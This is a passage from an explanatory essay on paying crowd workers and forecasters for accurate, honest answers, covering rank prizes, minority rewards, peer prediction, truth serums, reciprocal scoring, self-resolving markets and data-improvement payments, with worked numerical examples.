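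Zhang and Schoenebeck found that, for a large group of identical, risk-neutral workers, one prize for the top worker is the cheapest way to buy a given level of effort, provided that workers earn enough to take part, which they often don't. In an example with ten workers, an $80 prize leads each to put in $10 worth of effort but pays them only $8 on average. A bigger prize would change how hard they work, so the requester has to change how payment depends on rank. In that case, an equal prize for everyone above a certain rank does as well as any other payment based on rank.

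Labeling contests distort reporting for the same reason that forecasting contests do. A false report that lowers a worker's average score can still help her win if it makes the score more variable. Zhang and Schoenebeck add random noise to everyone's score before ranking them, which reduces the advantage of a variable score. They proved that if the underlying score rewards honesty on average, enough noise makes honest reporting the best response to honest rivals. Like ELF, this method encourages honesty by giving luck a larger role in choosing the winner. Careful work is then less likely to win, so the requester has to raise the prize.

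The evidence comes from simulations of 52 workers who each label 100 of 1,000 items, with error patterns taken from two real labelling projects. Rank payments cost much less than payments in proportion to scores for almost every level of effort, even with the noise. The simulated workers were identical and didn't mind risk, whereas real workers differ in skill and may well object to the risk of doing a day's careful work for no pay.

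In many contests, the sponsor uses only the winning entry. Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011), in *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, count the losers' wasted effort as the main disadvantage of holding a contest instead of hiring someone. A contest for labels avoids most of this waste because the requester also uses the losers' answers in the majority vote.

### When everyone watches the same thing

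These rules make individuals careful, but a requester with many participants usually wants the combined answer to be right. Ten careful people who rely on the same evidence will be right or wrong together. In *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, Mann and Helbing (2016) modelled how rewards affect what people pay attention to.

In their model, many independent factors each push a yes/no outcome up or down, and some push harder than others. Each person can observe only one factor and votes in the direction it points. The group's prediction is the majority vote. Once the outcome is known, people receive rewards, and those who earn less copy the choices of those who earn more. Mann and Helbing compared three rewards:

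- a fixed sum for every correct vote;
- a "market" reward, in which everyone who voted correctly shares a fixed pot;
- a "minority" reward, which pays for a correct vote only if fewer than half of the group voted correctly.

Suppose a firm's profit depends on sales, with a weight of 3, and on wages, rent, energy prices and the exchange rate, with a weight of 1 each. Each factor is equally likely to push profit up or down, independently of the others. Sales decide the outcome unless all four other factors point the other way, which happens one time in 16. Someone who predicts the direction of profit from sales alone is right 94% of the time, compared with 56% for someone who uses only rent.

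| Reward | Share of people who end up watching sales | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum for a correct vote | 100% | 94% |
| Shared pot | 87% | 94% |
| Correct minority votes only | Between a third and a half | 100% |

The shared pot makes the other factors more attractive, because someone who is right when the sales watchers are wrong splits the money with few people. But so many people still watch sales that they decide every vote. Under the minority reward, sales watchers earn nothing while they are a majority, and the others get paid whenever the sales watchers are wrong. People move away from sales until the remaining sales watchers can no longer outvote everyone else.

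The differences grow with the number of factors. In simulations with 10,000 factors, the majority was right about 65% of the time with the shared pot, about 80% when people were spread evenly over all the factors, and nearly always with the minority reward. With the shared pot, 90% of the factors received almost no attention.

Mann and Helbing conclude that prediction markets may neglect much of the available information. But unlike traders in a real market, the voters in their model can't see a price, bet more when they are surer, or correct someone else's forecast. A trader who sees a price based on sales can adjust it when she learns something about rent, and Hanson's market maker will pay her for doing so. The result applies more directly to schemes in which everyone casts one equal vote.

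### Copying and group rewards

People are even more likely to rely on the same evidence when they can see each other's answers. Suppose workers like the one in the example label a picture in turn, get a bonus for a correct answer, and can see what earlier workers said. If the first worker looked carefully, the second can be right 80% of the time by copying her. Looking for himself wouldn't raise that figure, because if he disagreed with her, each answer would be equally likely to be right. So he copies her to save the effort, as does everybody after him, and a hundred answers give no more information than the first.

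*Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022) shows that an extra reward for being right when few others are can keep people from simply following earlier answers. The majority becomes more likely to be right, while each individual becomes slightly less accurate on average. The result requires that people's own information is independent and doesn't mislead them all in the same direction.

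In 2019, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues tested a different remedy, rewarding people for the group's accuracy, in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*. They put 141 people into 23 groups and asked them to mark places on a map of London, for example where most of the city's Korean residents live. Everyone answered twice, and in some rounds they saw the group's average position before answering again. Participants could earn entries in a prize draw, either when their own final answer was right or when the group's average was.

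When people were rewarded individually, seeing the average made their answers more alike and the group's answer worse, and the researchers put the probability that these effects were real at over 99%. When people were rewarded as a group, the evidence that seeing the average had any effect was weak. This suggests that group rewards protect independent thinking, but the direct comparison of the two schemes is less convincing. Across all rounds, the probability that group error differed between them in the observed direction was only 65%, though in some of those rounds nobody saw an average, so copying was impossible.

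Group rewards are also an inefficient way to pay for effort. Suppose three workers each get a bonus when their majority answer is right. A worker's care affects the bonus only when the other two disagree, which happens 32% of the time, so each bonus has to be 52 cents. The average cost is 46.7 cents an answer, and it rises with the size of the group. This problem hardly arose for the London participants, who already had the knowledge they would use.

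A requester could instead reward each person for how much she improves the group's answer. According to Penn Today's *How to incentivize problem solving in groups*, the theoretical biologist Joshua Plotkin and his collaborators found that this makes groups smarter, whereas rewarding the most accurate individuals does not. The two rewards can favour different people. Suppose the right answer is 100 and nine people say 110. A tenth who says 108 is the most accurate but moves the average only to 109.8. If she says 80, she is the least accurate but moves the average to 107.

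That reward can also encourage false reports. Someone who believes the answer is 100 and expects the nine others to say 110 would do best to say 10, which brings the average to 100. Hanson's market maker avoids this problem for people who trade only once, because each trader sets the new forecast directly.

### Can people game minority rewards?

Mann and Helbing assume that people vote for whatever their evidence suggests, but people might vote differently when real money is at stake. Suppose the question is whether a machine will break down next week, which happens in 10% of weeks, and nearly everyone says no. A worker who inspects the machine, finds it healthy and says no earns nothing, because most people agree with her. If she says yes, she has at least a small chance of the reward, so she does best to say yes whatever she saw.

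Workers could also collude. For three people like the example worker, the reward for being the only one who is right has to be $4.17 to make a careful look worthwhile. Three honest workers would earn a combined average of 40 cents per question. If one of them looked carefully and the other two gave the opposite answer, they would collect $4.17 on 80% of the questions, and the majority label would be wrong on those questions. One person with three accounts could do this alone.

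The reward can also pay out too rarely. In the model, when attention is spread ideally, the majority is always right, so nobody earns anything. This does no harm in the model because observing a factor takes no effort, but people who have to work for their information would drop out until the group started making mistakes again.

For ordinary labelling, requesters can mostly avoid the problem that minority rewards solve, because hiding workers' answers from each other prevents copying at almost no cost. A requester who buys three labels for a picture wants three people to look at the same thing, so that their separate mistakes cancel out. If the mistakes are independent, the $4.17 reward costs an average of 13.3 cents per answer, the same as a plain bonus. But it pays out on fewer than one question in ten, so workers bear much more risk.

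Rewards for correct minority answers are more useful when careful workers tend to make the same mistake, such as labeling a wolf-like dog as a wolf. A worker who checked for a collar would then be worth paying extra. But to pay her, the requester has to learn the true answers for pictures that the majority got wrong. A requester who has those answers can use the same pictures as gold questions and pay every worker to check for a collar.

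## Paying when no correct answer is available

Bonuses, scoring rules, gold questions and contests all require the right answer to at least some of the questions. When nobody can supply one, as when people judge which of two chatbot replies is better, the requester can still pay them according to how their answers compare with other people's.

### Paying for a match

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two workers when they give the same answer. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game based on this rule. Two players saw the same picture, typed descriptions of it, and scored when their descriptions matched. The game collected labels for the pictures without anyone checking the answers.

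If the example worker's partner looks carefully and answers honestly, she will match him 68% of the time by looking carefully too, since they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. If she guesses, they match half the time. The reward for a match must therefore be 27.8 cents to cover her 5 cents of effort, and the requester pays 18.9 cents per answer on average. A bonus for correct answers would average only 13.3 cents, because her partner is wrong a fifth of the time and a match is therefore weaker evidence that she looked carefully. If half the other workers guess, the reward for a match has to double.

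A worse problem is that two workers who always say "yes" match every time. Each collects 27.8 cents without doing the work, while two careful workers each net 13.9 cents after subtracting the cost of their effort. The workers who always say "yes" may not even need to talk to each other, since "yes" is an obvious answer to settle on.

Matching also discourages people from using what they know. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because a partner is unlikely to know the exact species. The same happens with yes/no questions when one answer is rare. For the machine that breaks down in 10% of weeks, suppose each inspector is right about the coming week 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is going to fail. If one inspector's check points to a breakdown, there is still only a 31% chance of one and a 38% chance that a second inspector reached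 the same conclusion, so she is more likely to match him by saying no.

### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed treating each answer as a forecast of what someone else will say. If the first inspector says yes, the requester records a forecast that the second inspector has a 38% chance of saying yes. If she says no, the requester records 22%, the chance she would expect if her inspection had found nothing wrong. A proper scoring rule then sets her pay by comparing the forecast with his answer. If she thinks the machine will fail, 38% is her honest forecast, so saying yes has the higher expected pay. She never has to state a probability, because the requester converts her answer into one.

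With the quadratic rule, the inspector has the same incentive as if a matching yes paid about 2.3 times as much as a matching no. Honesty is best for her at any ratio between 1.6 and 3.6, but to find that range the requester needs to know how often machines fail and how accurate inspectors are. If the inspectors know that this machine fails in only 1% of weeks, the ratio has to be between 3.5 and 4 for honesty to be best, and at 2.3 every inspector does best to say no.

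Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions*, proved that this difficulty is unavoidable when the requester asks one question and doesn't know what participants believed beforehand. For example, people in one poll might start out expecting 40% of the crowd to say yes, while people in another expect 60%. A woman in the first poll privately favours yes, takes this as evidence about the crowd and raises her estimate to 50%. A man in the second favours no and lowers his estimate to 50%. Both now expect the same answers from other people, so under any given payment rule the same report is best for both of them. One of them can therefore expect to earn at least as much by lying as by telling the truth.

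Jurca and Faltings offer a fallback called helpful reporting. The requester publishes a running tally of the answers, and the payments lead people to push the tally towards what they think the crowd believes. Suppose everyone expects 40% of people to favour A, 40% to favour B and 20% to favour C, while the tally starts at a third each. Someone who favours C should say A or B, because C is already over-represented. Once the tally is close to what people expect, honest answers pay best, and everyone can learn from them. Jurca and Faltings proved that the tally eventually approaches the true distribution of opinion if participants start with the same expectations. But a requester who wants each person's own answer can't use this method, because some of the answers are deliberately false.

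### The truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the missing information from the participants. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The score for an answer is

ln(share who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

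The rule works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everybody else's. An inspector who expects a breakdown predicts that 38% of a large group of inspectors will say yes, while one who doesn't predicts 22%. Anyone who expects a breakdown therefore thinks the average prediction is too low and "yes" will be surprisingly common.

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
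| The machine is going to fail | +0.85 | −1.17 |
| The machine is fine | −0.19 | +0.07 |

An inspector who thinks a breakdown has a 31% chance earns 0.13 on average if she says yes and loses 0.31 on average if she says no. She does best to say yes, even though the machine is probably fine and most inspectors will probably say no.

The original rule needs a large group because it compares predictions with the share of participants who gave each answer. Later versions work with two or three people. The rule also assumes that people start with the same beliefs, but Lehmann notes that data from many studies contradict this. Because the rule compares answers only with one another, participants who coordinate on false answers can earn at least as much as honest participants.

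### Subtracting agreement on other questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed a payment rule under which workers earn nothing from blind agreement. It pays a worker for agreeing with someone else about the same item, and charges her the same amount if her answer also agrees with what someone said about an unrelated item. Two workers who always say yes agree on everything, so the bonus and the charge cancel out.

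When the example worker looks carefully, she agrees with a careful partner 68% of the time on the same picture and 50% of the time on unrelated ones. A bonus of 27.8 cents for agreeing on the same picture and an equal charge for agreeing on unrelated ones give her 5 cents on average. If she guesses, both rates are 50% and she earns nothing on average. Under limited liability no payment can fall below zero, so the requester has to add 27.8 cents to every payment, which raises the average cost to 32.8 cents.

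| Rule | Average cost, charges allowed | Average cost, no charges | Careful worker's gain after effort, no charges | Gain if everyone says yes without looking, no charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a correct answer | 5 cents | 13.3 cents | 8.3 cents | 8.3 cents |
| Reward for matching | 5 cents | 18.9 cents | 13.9 cents | 27.8 cents |
| Matching minus unrelated agreement | 5 cents | 32.8 cents | 27.8 cents | 27.8 cents |

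These are the smallest payments that make care worthwhile. If the requester pays slightly more, careful workers do best under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but under simple matching workers who always say yes still do far better. The requester can probably avoid much of the extra cost by totaling payments and charges over a batch of work instead of settling after each answer. Over 20 pictures, a careful worker earns $1 on average and owes money only about 9% of the time, so a modest base payment would cover most of the charges.

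The rule also works for the machines even if the requester doesn't know how often they fail. Across many machines, 26% of inspections point to a breakdown. An inspector who expects a breakdown thinks there is a 38% chance that a colleague looking at the same machine will say yes, and a 26% chance that a colleague looking at another machine will. For that inspector, answering yes is therefore worth 12 points more than chance agreement, and answering no is worth 12 points less. Jurca and Faltings's proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only payments based on answers to a single question.

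Goran Radanovic, Boi Faltings and Radu Jurca developed the peer truth serum, which also uses the answers to other questions. It divides the reward for a match by how common the answer is. When 26% of inspections point to a breakdown, a matching yes pays 2.8 times as much as a matching no, which is inside the range that makes honesty best. If machines fail in only 1% of weeks, the ratio automatically rises to 3.9, which is again inside the range.

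Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is for yes/no questions. In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended it to questions with more possible answers. Their rule, correlated agreement, pays for any pair of answers that appears on the same item more often than it would by chance. For example, if four-star and five-star ratings appear together that often, the rule pays when one guest gives a hotel four stars and another gives it five. The drawback is that a guest then loses nothing by reporting four stars instead of five, or the reverse.

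No rule of this kind can detect a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they saw, because their answers agree in the same pattern as honest ones. Such a conspiracy is hard to organise and brings no extra money, so it is probably a small worry in practice. A more serious worry is that workers may rely on the same misleading clue, such as a picture's file name, or on the same AI assistant. Their answers then match more often on the same item than across different items, so the rule pays them as if they had looked.

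A single partner's answer is also a noisy standard for judging a worker's. In *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018) estimate the true labels from everyone's answers and pay each worker according to how well her answers fit the estimate. If the example worker were paid for matching the majority of three other careful workers, which is right 89.6% of the time, the average cost would be 15.5 cents instead of 18.9. Hu and colleagues also don't assume that the requester knows how burdensome workers find careful work. Their program adjusts the pay and learns from how the estimated accuracy changes, though they tested it on simulated workers.

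### What people do under these rules

The theory shows that nobody gains by lying under peer prediction if everyone else is honest, but it doesn't show that people will settle on honesty. Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Trick or Treat* (2014), a game played by 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk. Players imagined visiting a house on Halloween. At one type of house, 20% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest gummy bears. At the other type, 70% were M&M's. Each player privately received a sweet and told a clown which kind it was, and the clown paid according to how the players' claims compared. The instructions made it clear that players could claim either sweet.

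In the first version, three players played 20 rounds together. In each round, a player earned $1.50 if she and a randomly chosen partner both claimed M&M's, $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and 10 or 30 cents if their claims differed. Her final payment was her average over the rounds. Honest players could expect 91 cents a round. All three players claimed M&M's regardless of what they had received in 8% of games at the start and about 46% by the end. Everyone was honest at the end of only about 5% of games.

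Gao and colleagues then changed the payments to make this coordination harder. When both kinds of match paid $1.50, players settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common sweet, in 36% of games. In another version, four players earned only 15 cents each if they all made the same claim, compared with an expected 50 cents for honesty. Fewer than 2% of those games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, but none ended with everyone being honest.

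Players who received a flat 90 cents a round did much better, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. However, they played alone and couldn't see anyone else's claims, so payment wasn't the only difference between the groups. Telling the truth also took no effort, since the sweet was on the screen. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice for players on flat pay, and that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes effort. The example worker would guess if paid a flat rate.

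The game also made it easy for players to coordinate. They met the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of past claims, whereas a labelling firm can pair workers at random and hide the answers. The game used a 2009 version of peer prediction rather than Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which would have paid players nothing for always claiming M&M's.

Lehmann describes an experiment by Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee in which participants chose how much effort to make. They had to say which of two boxes of marbles the researchers had chosen, and could draw marbles from that box by doing an extra unpaid task for each draw. Some got fixed pay, and some won money for picking the right box. A third group made what the researchers call peer bets, whose value depended on other participants' choices. The people betting on the right box did the most extra tasks, followed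 by the peer bettors and then those on fixed pay. More draws led to better answers. The researchers explained the payments in full, which few other studies have done.

A peer bet resembles a prediction market on the crowd's own answers. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays one cent for each percent of inspectors who buy it. An inspector who expects a breakdown thinks 38% will buy, so she buys, while an inspector who doesn't expect one thinks 22% will buy, so he sells. This is easier to explain than a truth serum score, but the organiser has to know enough to set a price between 22 and 38 cents.

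Most of the evidence in favour of the Bayesian truth serum comes from studies that didn't explain the scoring to participants. Prelec himself suggested telling them only that honesty would earn them the most, which Lehmann calls the intimidation method. This seems to work. In a study by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Those who received a small payment for every name they claimed to know claimed more of the invented ones, but telling people that the scoring rewarded honesty almost eliminated the exaggeration. In the same research, people who actually donated part of their earnings gave 44% on average. Those who only said what they would donate named 77%, or 47% if they were also told that honesty paid.

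The promise had a smaller effect in a study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, in which students voted on donating to a public good. 40% voted to donate when the vote was real, compared with 81% when it was hypothetical. The promise lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. A later study by Baillon and colleagues found no effect on questions about people's own health, well-being and language knowledge, perhaps because nobody had much reason to lie about them.

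These results show how people behave when they believe that honesty pays, not whether the payment rule itself makes them honest. When Morgan Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid more for heads and high numbers, the promise that honesty pays made the reports more honest. Showing people their scores during the task added little. Frank and colleagues also paid their bonus to the top third of scorers, which distorts incentives, as other rank-based prizes do. The promise isn't strictly true, because honesty pays best only if the other participants are honest too. Lehmann worries that people who discover this will stop trusting researchers.

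Weaver and Prelec's study contains a better test. In one experiment they made no promise and showed people their truth serum scores after each answer. People claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the scores. The peer truth serum also improved the data slightly but significantly in two trials, one in a class whose students marked each other's work and one that collected personal information from online workers. The researchers described its basic features to participants and checked their understanding, though Lehmann doubts that this established whether they understood the rule itself. He concludes that nobody should yet adopt any of these rules in science, policy or business, and that the rules need to outperform simply asking people, which often works well.

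### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Forecasters face the same problem when the outcome is decades away or nobody will ever observe it. Scoring them against somebody else's forecast instead makes them too cautious. Suppose the example worker is 80% sure of yes after a careful look, and the requester scores her against the forecast of another careful worker. He will say 80% if his look agrees with hers and 20% if it doesn't. She expects him to say 61% on average, so her best report under the quadratic rule is 61%.

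The distortion shrinks as the reference forecast uses more information. If it combines three careful looks by other people, her best report is 70%, and with ten it is 78%. A well-informed forecast can therefore be used in place of the correct answer, much as the majority label from several labellers can.

In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a method called reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides forecasters into groups and rewards each group for how close its median forecast is to another group's. A median reflects many people's information, and groups find it harder to collude than pairs do.

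In their main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online completed ten forecasting tasks. Some received fixed pay, some were paid under a proper scoring rule, and some were told they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a group of superforecasters. Both ways of paying for accuracy produced significantly better forecasts than fixed pay. People predicting the superforecasters were slightly less accurate than those scored on outcomes, but the difference could be due to chance. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored on outcomes.

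This is probably the best evidence that a reference forecast can replace an outcome. But the participants had good reason to think that superforecasters would be close to the truth, and might have behaved differently if they had been predicting the forecasts of people like themselves. An expert with unusual knowledge still has the lynx-spotter's problem, because the other group's median is unlikely to reflect that knowledge. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. The teams gave fairly similar answers, but nobody can check whether those answers were accurate.

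Requesters can use the same comparison to find good forecasters without changing what anyone earns. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues scored forecasts against the outcome when it was known and against the crowd's average when it wasn't. In data from two past tournaments, this method identified skilled forecasters earlier than scoring only settled questions did. The advantage faded as more outcomes came in, so the method is most useful for judging people with short records.

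### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply the idea to Hanson's market maker. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a new probability. After each one, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it puts the chance of yes at r, a forecaster who moved the market from p to q receives

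b · [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

With b at 39.5 cents, as in the earlier example, someone who moves the price from 50% to 80% earns 17.5 cents if the last forecast is 98% and loses 8.8 cents if it is 50%. If the market had paid based on the outcome instead, and the event had happened, she would have earned 18.6 cents.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because too few people come after them for a fair comparison. If the sponsor wants about 20 forecasters to be scored and six to receive the fee, the market should close with a probability of 1 in 26 after each forecast. A forecaster doesn't know which group she will be in and has a 21% chance of getting the fee, so she still has reason to take the question seriously.

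The proof starts from the fact that a rational forecaster who reports honestly, and whom later forecasters believe, expects their forecasts to equal her own on average, since she can't predict which way new information will push them. But the last forecaster has seen her report, and the payment is higher when two confident forecasts agree than when two hesitant ones do, so she might gain by exaggerating to push later forecasters towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues show that her influence shrinks by a constant factor with each later forecaster who has independent information. Once enough of them have contributed, any false report that she could pass off as genuine lowers her expected payment through inaccuracy by more than her influence raises it. For forecasters like the example worker, their formula requires six.

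The guarantee depends on later forecasters bringing new information, which they may not do if gathering it takes effort. In the earlier market example, a careful look was worth only 1.8 cents once the price had reached 94%, so nobody would pay 5 cents to take one. The last forecast would then repeat the earlier ones. If forecasters expect this, the first can move the price to 99% without looking at anything and collect about 25 cents when the others leave it there. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that everyone arrives with some information, and mention the effort of gathering it as a subject for future work. They point out that when everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody is paid because nobody improves on anyone else's, but whoever moves the opening price would still be paid.

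Lehmann makes a broader objection to markets of this type. He was discussing an earlier design by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in which an ordinary market closes at a random time and contracts pay the closing price. Lehmann calls this a bubble without a fundamental value, because a contract is worth only what traders will say it is worth. The objection applies less directly to the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, who prove that honesty is an equilibrium. But their forecasters also have to believe that the others are honest, and nothing outside the market will correct them if they are wrong.

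Experiments haven't shown clearly whether self-settling markets are as accurate as ordinary ones. Ahlstrom-Vij had people trade on the share of black balls in an urn after seeing some draws, and his self-settling market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But very few participants passed a check of whether they understood the rules, so they may have thought they were in an ordinary market. Christian Slamka and colleagues compared three self-settling designs with an ordinary market and found them slightly worse. Their study had only 78 participants, whose forecasts on yes/no questions were no better than chance.

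Organisers have also settled a market this way out of necessity. Psychologists traded on which findings would hold up in Many Labs 2, a large replication project, but the repeat studies took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices. None of the traders objected, and the prices correctly predicted the results for 75% of the findings. However, the traders had all expected the studies to decide their payments.

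### Comparisons between replies

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule assumes that the items used to calculate its charge are unrelated, but labellers' comparisons of chatbot replies are often related. If reply A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, use this connection to check workers' answers. Suppose a worker says that A is better than B. The requester looks at one other worker's comparison of A with a third reply, C, and another's comparison of B with C. If their answers put A above C and C above B, the first worker earns a bonus. If they put B above C and C above A, she pays a charge of the same size. Otherwise she gets no bonus and pays no charge. Nobody else has to judge the same pair, which helps when there are thousands of replies and each pair is judged only once.

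This method gives a weaker signal than having someone else judge the same pair. Suppose the three replies have a true order and each careful comparison is right 80% of the time. The example worker then needs a bonus and charge of 41.7 cents each, compared with 27.8 cents when someone else judges the same pair. The average cost is still 5 cents if charges are allowed, but 46.7 cents if they aren't.

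In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask workers to rank several replies and go back to paying for simple agreement. A worker gains a point for every pair of replies that she and another worker put in the same order and loses one for every pair they put in opposite orders. If she ranks three replies A, B, C and the other worker ranks them A, C, B, she scores 2 − 1 = 1. With only two replies, this is the same as the matching rule, and it costs 18.9 cents without charges.

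Paying for agreement works better here than it did for the machines because neither reply is more likely beforehand. A worker who knew nothing about A or B and then prefers A should think that her colleagues probably prefer A too, whereas an inspector who expected a breakdown knew that her colleagues probably didn't. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for workers in several standard models of how people rank things, even when some workers are more careful than others.

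They also prove that honest ranking gives a worker the best chance of reaching any given score, provided that her colleagues are honest. This is stronger than the guarantee most rules offer, which is only that honesty gives the highest average score. That is of little use to someone who needs a minimum score to be hired again. This rule would work with a pass mark, and for workers who dislike risk.

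Workers could still coordinate by always ranking the replies in the order shown. The requester can prevent this by shuffling the replies separately for each worker, and Chen and colleagues suggest rewording them too. As with repeated pairs, shuffling alone wouldn't stop people who always favour the longer reply. The models also describe workers who differ more in accuracy than in values. On a moral question, someone who knows that most people disagree with her would earn more by giving the majority's answer. Developers often most want to know how much people differ on such questions.

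Both papers calculated what people in an existing survey of sushi preferences would have earned, and found that honest answers generally paid better than false ones. Neither paper tested its payments on workers who could respond to them. Lehmann objects to similar exercises with old forecasts, because a payment rule is meant to change what people do, and the people in the data did not know about the rule.

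## Paying for data by how much it improves an estimate or a model

Agreement rules suit questions with a few possible answers, because two workers can easily give the same one. Two people who measure the air pollution on a street will almost never report exactly the same number, so the requester can instead pay each person by how close their reading comes to an estimate made from the other people's readings. A requester who wants to train a model can pay people by how much their data reduces the model's errors, so that each contribution works like a trade in a prediction market.

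### Distance from other people's measurements

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, study a requester who buys measurements and fits a formula to them. Each worker measures one point and decides how much care to take. More care makes her reading less noisy, and her errors average zero however careless she is. The requester pays her

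c − d · (y − ŷ)²,

where y is her reading and ŷ is the value the requester predicts for her point from everyone else's readings. The requester sets the constants c and d in advance.

The gap between y and ŷ combines the error in her reading with the error in the prediction. Squaring the gap gives the square of each error, plus a term that multiplies the two together. That term averages zero if her errors are independent of other people's. Her expected pay is therefore

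c − d · (variance of her reading + average squared error of the prediction).

The variance is the average squared error of her own reading, and it is the only part she can influence. Careless colleagues make the prediction worse and lower her pay by the same amount whether or not she takes care.

Suppose three workers measure the pollution on the same street, and the requester predicts each reading by averaging the other two. Each worker is penalized d times the squared difference between their reading and its prediction. Measuring carefully takes effort that a worker values at 6 cents, and it cuts the variance of a reading from 4 to 1. This lowers the worker's expected penalty by 3d, so d must be at least 2 cents per squared unit to make careful measurement worthwhile.

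| The other two workers | Her average penalty if careful | Her average penalty if careless | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 cents | 9 cents | 6 cents |
| Careless | 6 cents | 12 cents | 6 cents |

When a requester pays for matching yes/no answers, by contrast, the reward has to double if half the other workers guess.

With c at 9 cents, a careful worker with careful colleagues receives 6 cents on average, which is exactly the value of her effort. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a requester can always pay workers exactly the value of their effort on average, and so does as well as one who can observe everyone's effort. The requester first calculates who should measure which point and how carefully, as if it could dictate both. It then sets each worker's d so that, at the planned level of care, one more cent of effort saves her one cent in penalties.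 Finding the best plan can take too much computation, but the payments work equally well with an approximate plan.

The low cost depends on charging workers for bad readings. If errors follow a bell curve, a careful worker owes money about 8% of the time in this example. If the requester waived those charges, being careful would raise a worker's expected pay by only 2.1 cents, because careless workers make most of the large errors and would benefit most from the waiver. Raising c and d together until careful work was worth the effort again would bring the average cost to 18.6 cents. The requester also has to know how much each worker's accuracy improves with effort, which is hard to learn about strangers.

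A more serious gap is that the model assumes workers choose how carefully to measure but always report what they find. Real workers could agree to report 40 without measuring anything, and each would collect the full 9 cents, while careful workers' pay only makes up for their effort.

Honest workers with unusual readings are also paid less. Suppose the requester fits a line to pollution readings taken at different distances from a motorway, and a bus depot raises the level on one street by 3 units above that line. Taking a careful reading is still worth 6 cents to the worker there, but reporting the true level costs her an extra 18 cents on average. If she knows roughly how polluted the other streets are, she earns more by reporting a number near the line, and the requester never learns about the depot.

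### Betting on a better program

Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, proposed a scheme that rewards people for changes that improve the current estimate. They were responding to the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions of other, hidden ratings beat a baseline by 10%. Netflix apparently got more than $1 million worth of effort from the winners. But a 9.9% improvement would have earned nothing, and a 20% improvement no more than a 10% one. Teams also had good reason to keep their methods secret, so most of the losers' work went to waste.

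In Abernethy and Frongillo's crowdsourced learning mechanism, the sponsor publishes its current prediction program, called the hypothesis. Anyone can propose a change by leaving a deposit that covers her largest possible loss. The sponsor adopts the change and publishes the new version for the next person to improve. When betting closes, the sponsor reveals test data that nobody has seen. Each participant then gets her deposit back, plus or minus an amount proportional to how much her change reduced or increased the error on that data. Hanson's market maker is the special case in which the hypothesis is a set of probabilities and the error is the logarithmic score.

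Suppose the sponsor pays $1,000 for each 0.01 cut in a program's average squared error.

| Participant | Error before her or his change | Error after | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.00 | 0.92 | +$8,000 |
| Ben | 0.92 | 0.95 | −$3,000 |
| Chloe | 0.95 | 0.85 | +$10,000 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.85 | +$15,000 |

The intermediate errors cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the overall improvement. Chloe earned $3,000 of her profit by undoing Ben's mistake, and that money came from Ben. The sponsor can't lose more than $100,000, the price of reducing the error to zero, no matter how many people take part. A sponsor with a smaller budget can scale all the payments down.

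The sponsor also recovers part of its loss if the crowd makes the estimate worse. If each 0.01 reduction in error is worth $2,000 to the sponsor, the improvement in the table is worth $30,000 and costs $15,000. If the participants had raised the error by 0.05, the sponsor would have lost $10,000 in value but collected $5,000 from them. If it paid the full $2,000 for each 0.01, it would end up equally well off whatever the crowd did, and would have no reason to hold the contest.

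The deposits are the main practical obstacle, as they are in a market with an automated market maker. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving vouchers to the first participants, which adds to the sponsor's cost. For some measures of error, the sponsor can turn the scheme into a market in shares, so that people can sell their bets before the end. They prove this is impossible for other measures, including the usual average squared error of a fitted regression line.

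They also suggest paying in instalments, because participants like to see how they are doing. At regular intervals the sponsor would pick some of the test items at random, freeze the predictions for them and pay everyone who had changed those predictions. A firm could even combine gold questions with a market by posting items that nobody has labelled, collecting the crowd's predictions for all of them, and labelling only a small secret sample by hand.

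### Selling a data point

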